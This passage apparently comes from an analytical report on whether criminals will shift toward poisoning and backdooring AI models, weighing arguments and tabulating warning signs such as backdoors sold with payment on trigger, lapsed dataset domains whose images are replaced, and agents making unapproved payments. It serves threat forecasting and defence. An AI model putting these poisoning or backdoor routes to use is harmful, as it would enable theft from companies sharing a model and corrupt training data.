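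The rising value of what models control is a good argument for expecting more poisoning and other laborious attacks. Lucas made an early version of it, arguing that advertisers would pay to influence a popular model's training data because so many people would ask it what to buy. Sceptics such as Hughes and colleagues can accept that models are becoming more valuable and still reply that criminals will reach the money by stealing passwords and deceiving people, as they have with AI access keys. The sceptics have the better evidence so far, but it comes from a period when few AI agents could spend much money on their own.

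### Signs that the balance has moved

| Sign | What it would suggest | Situation in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| The price of access to company networks rises for a year or more | Ordinary attacks have become harder | The average price fell from about $1,427 to $439 in three years |
| Companies that share a model, but no supplier or stolen login, lose money in the same way | Somebody has made a backdoor pay | No known case |
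| Criminals sell backdoors in named models and take payment only once the trigger works | Specialists have cut the cost and can prove their results | They sell prompt-injection tools, and companies openly sell influence over AI answers |
| Access brokers charge extra for logins to data-labelling systems | Buyers see a use for training data | Thieves sort stolen logins for AI access, which they can resell |
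| Buyers of lapsed web domains replace the pictures that datasets point to | Poisoning pays better than advertising | A search published in 2023 found a speculator showing advertisements |
| Many AI agents can make large payments to new recipients without approval | Larger payouts, but for prompt injection too | Few can |

A rise in the price of access would be the easiest of these to track, but it could also mean that more gangs were competing for the same logins. The rise would be more convincing evidence if ransomware income fell at the same time.

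Thefts through a shared model would be the strongest evidence and probably the slowest to appear. Each company would see only its own losses, so someone with records from many companies, such as an insurer or the model's developer, would have to notice the pattern. Other criminals might learn of the method and copy it before then.
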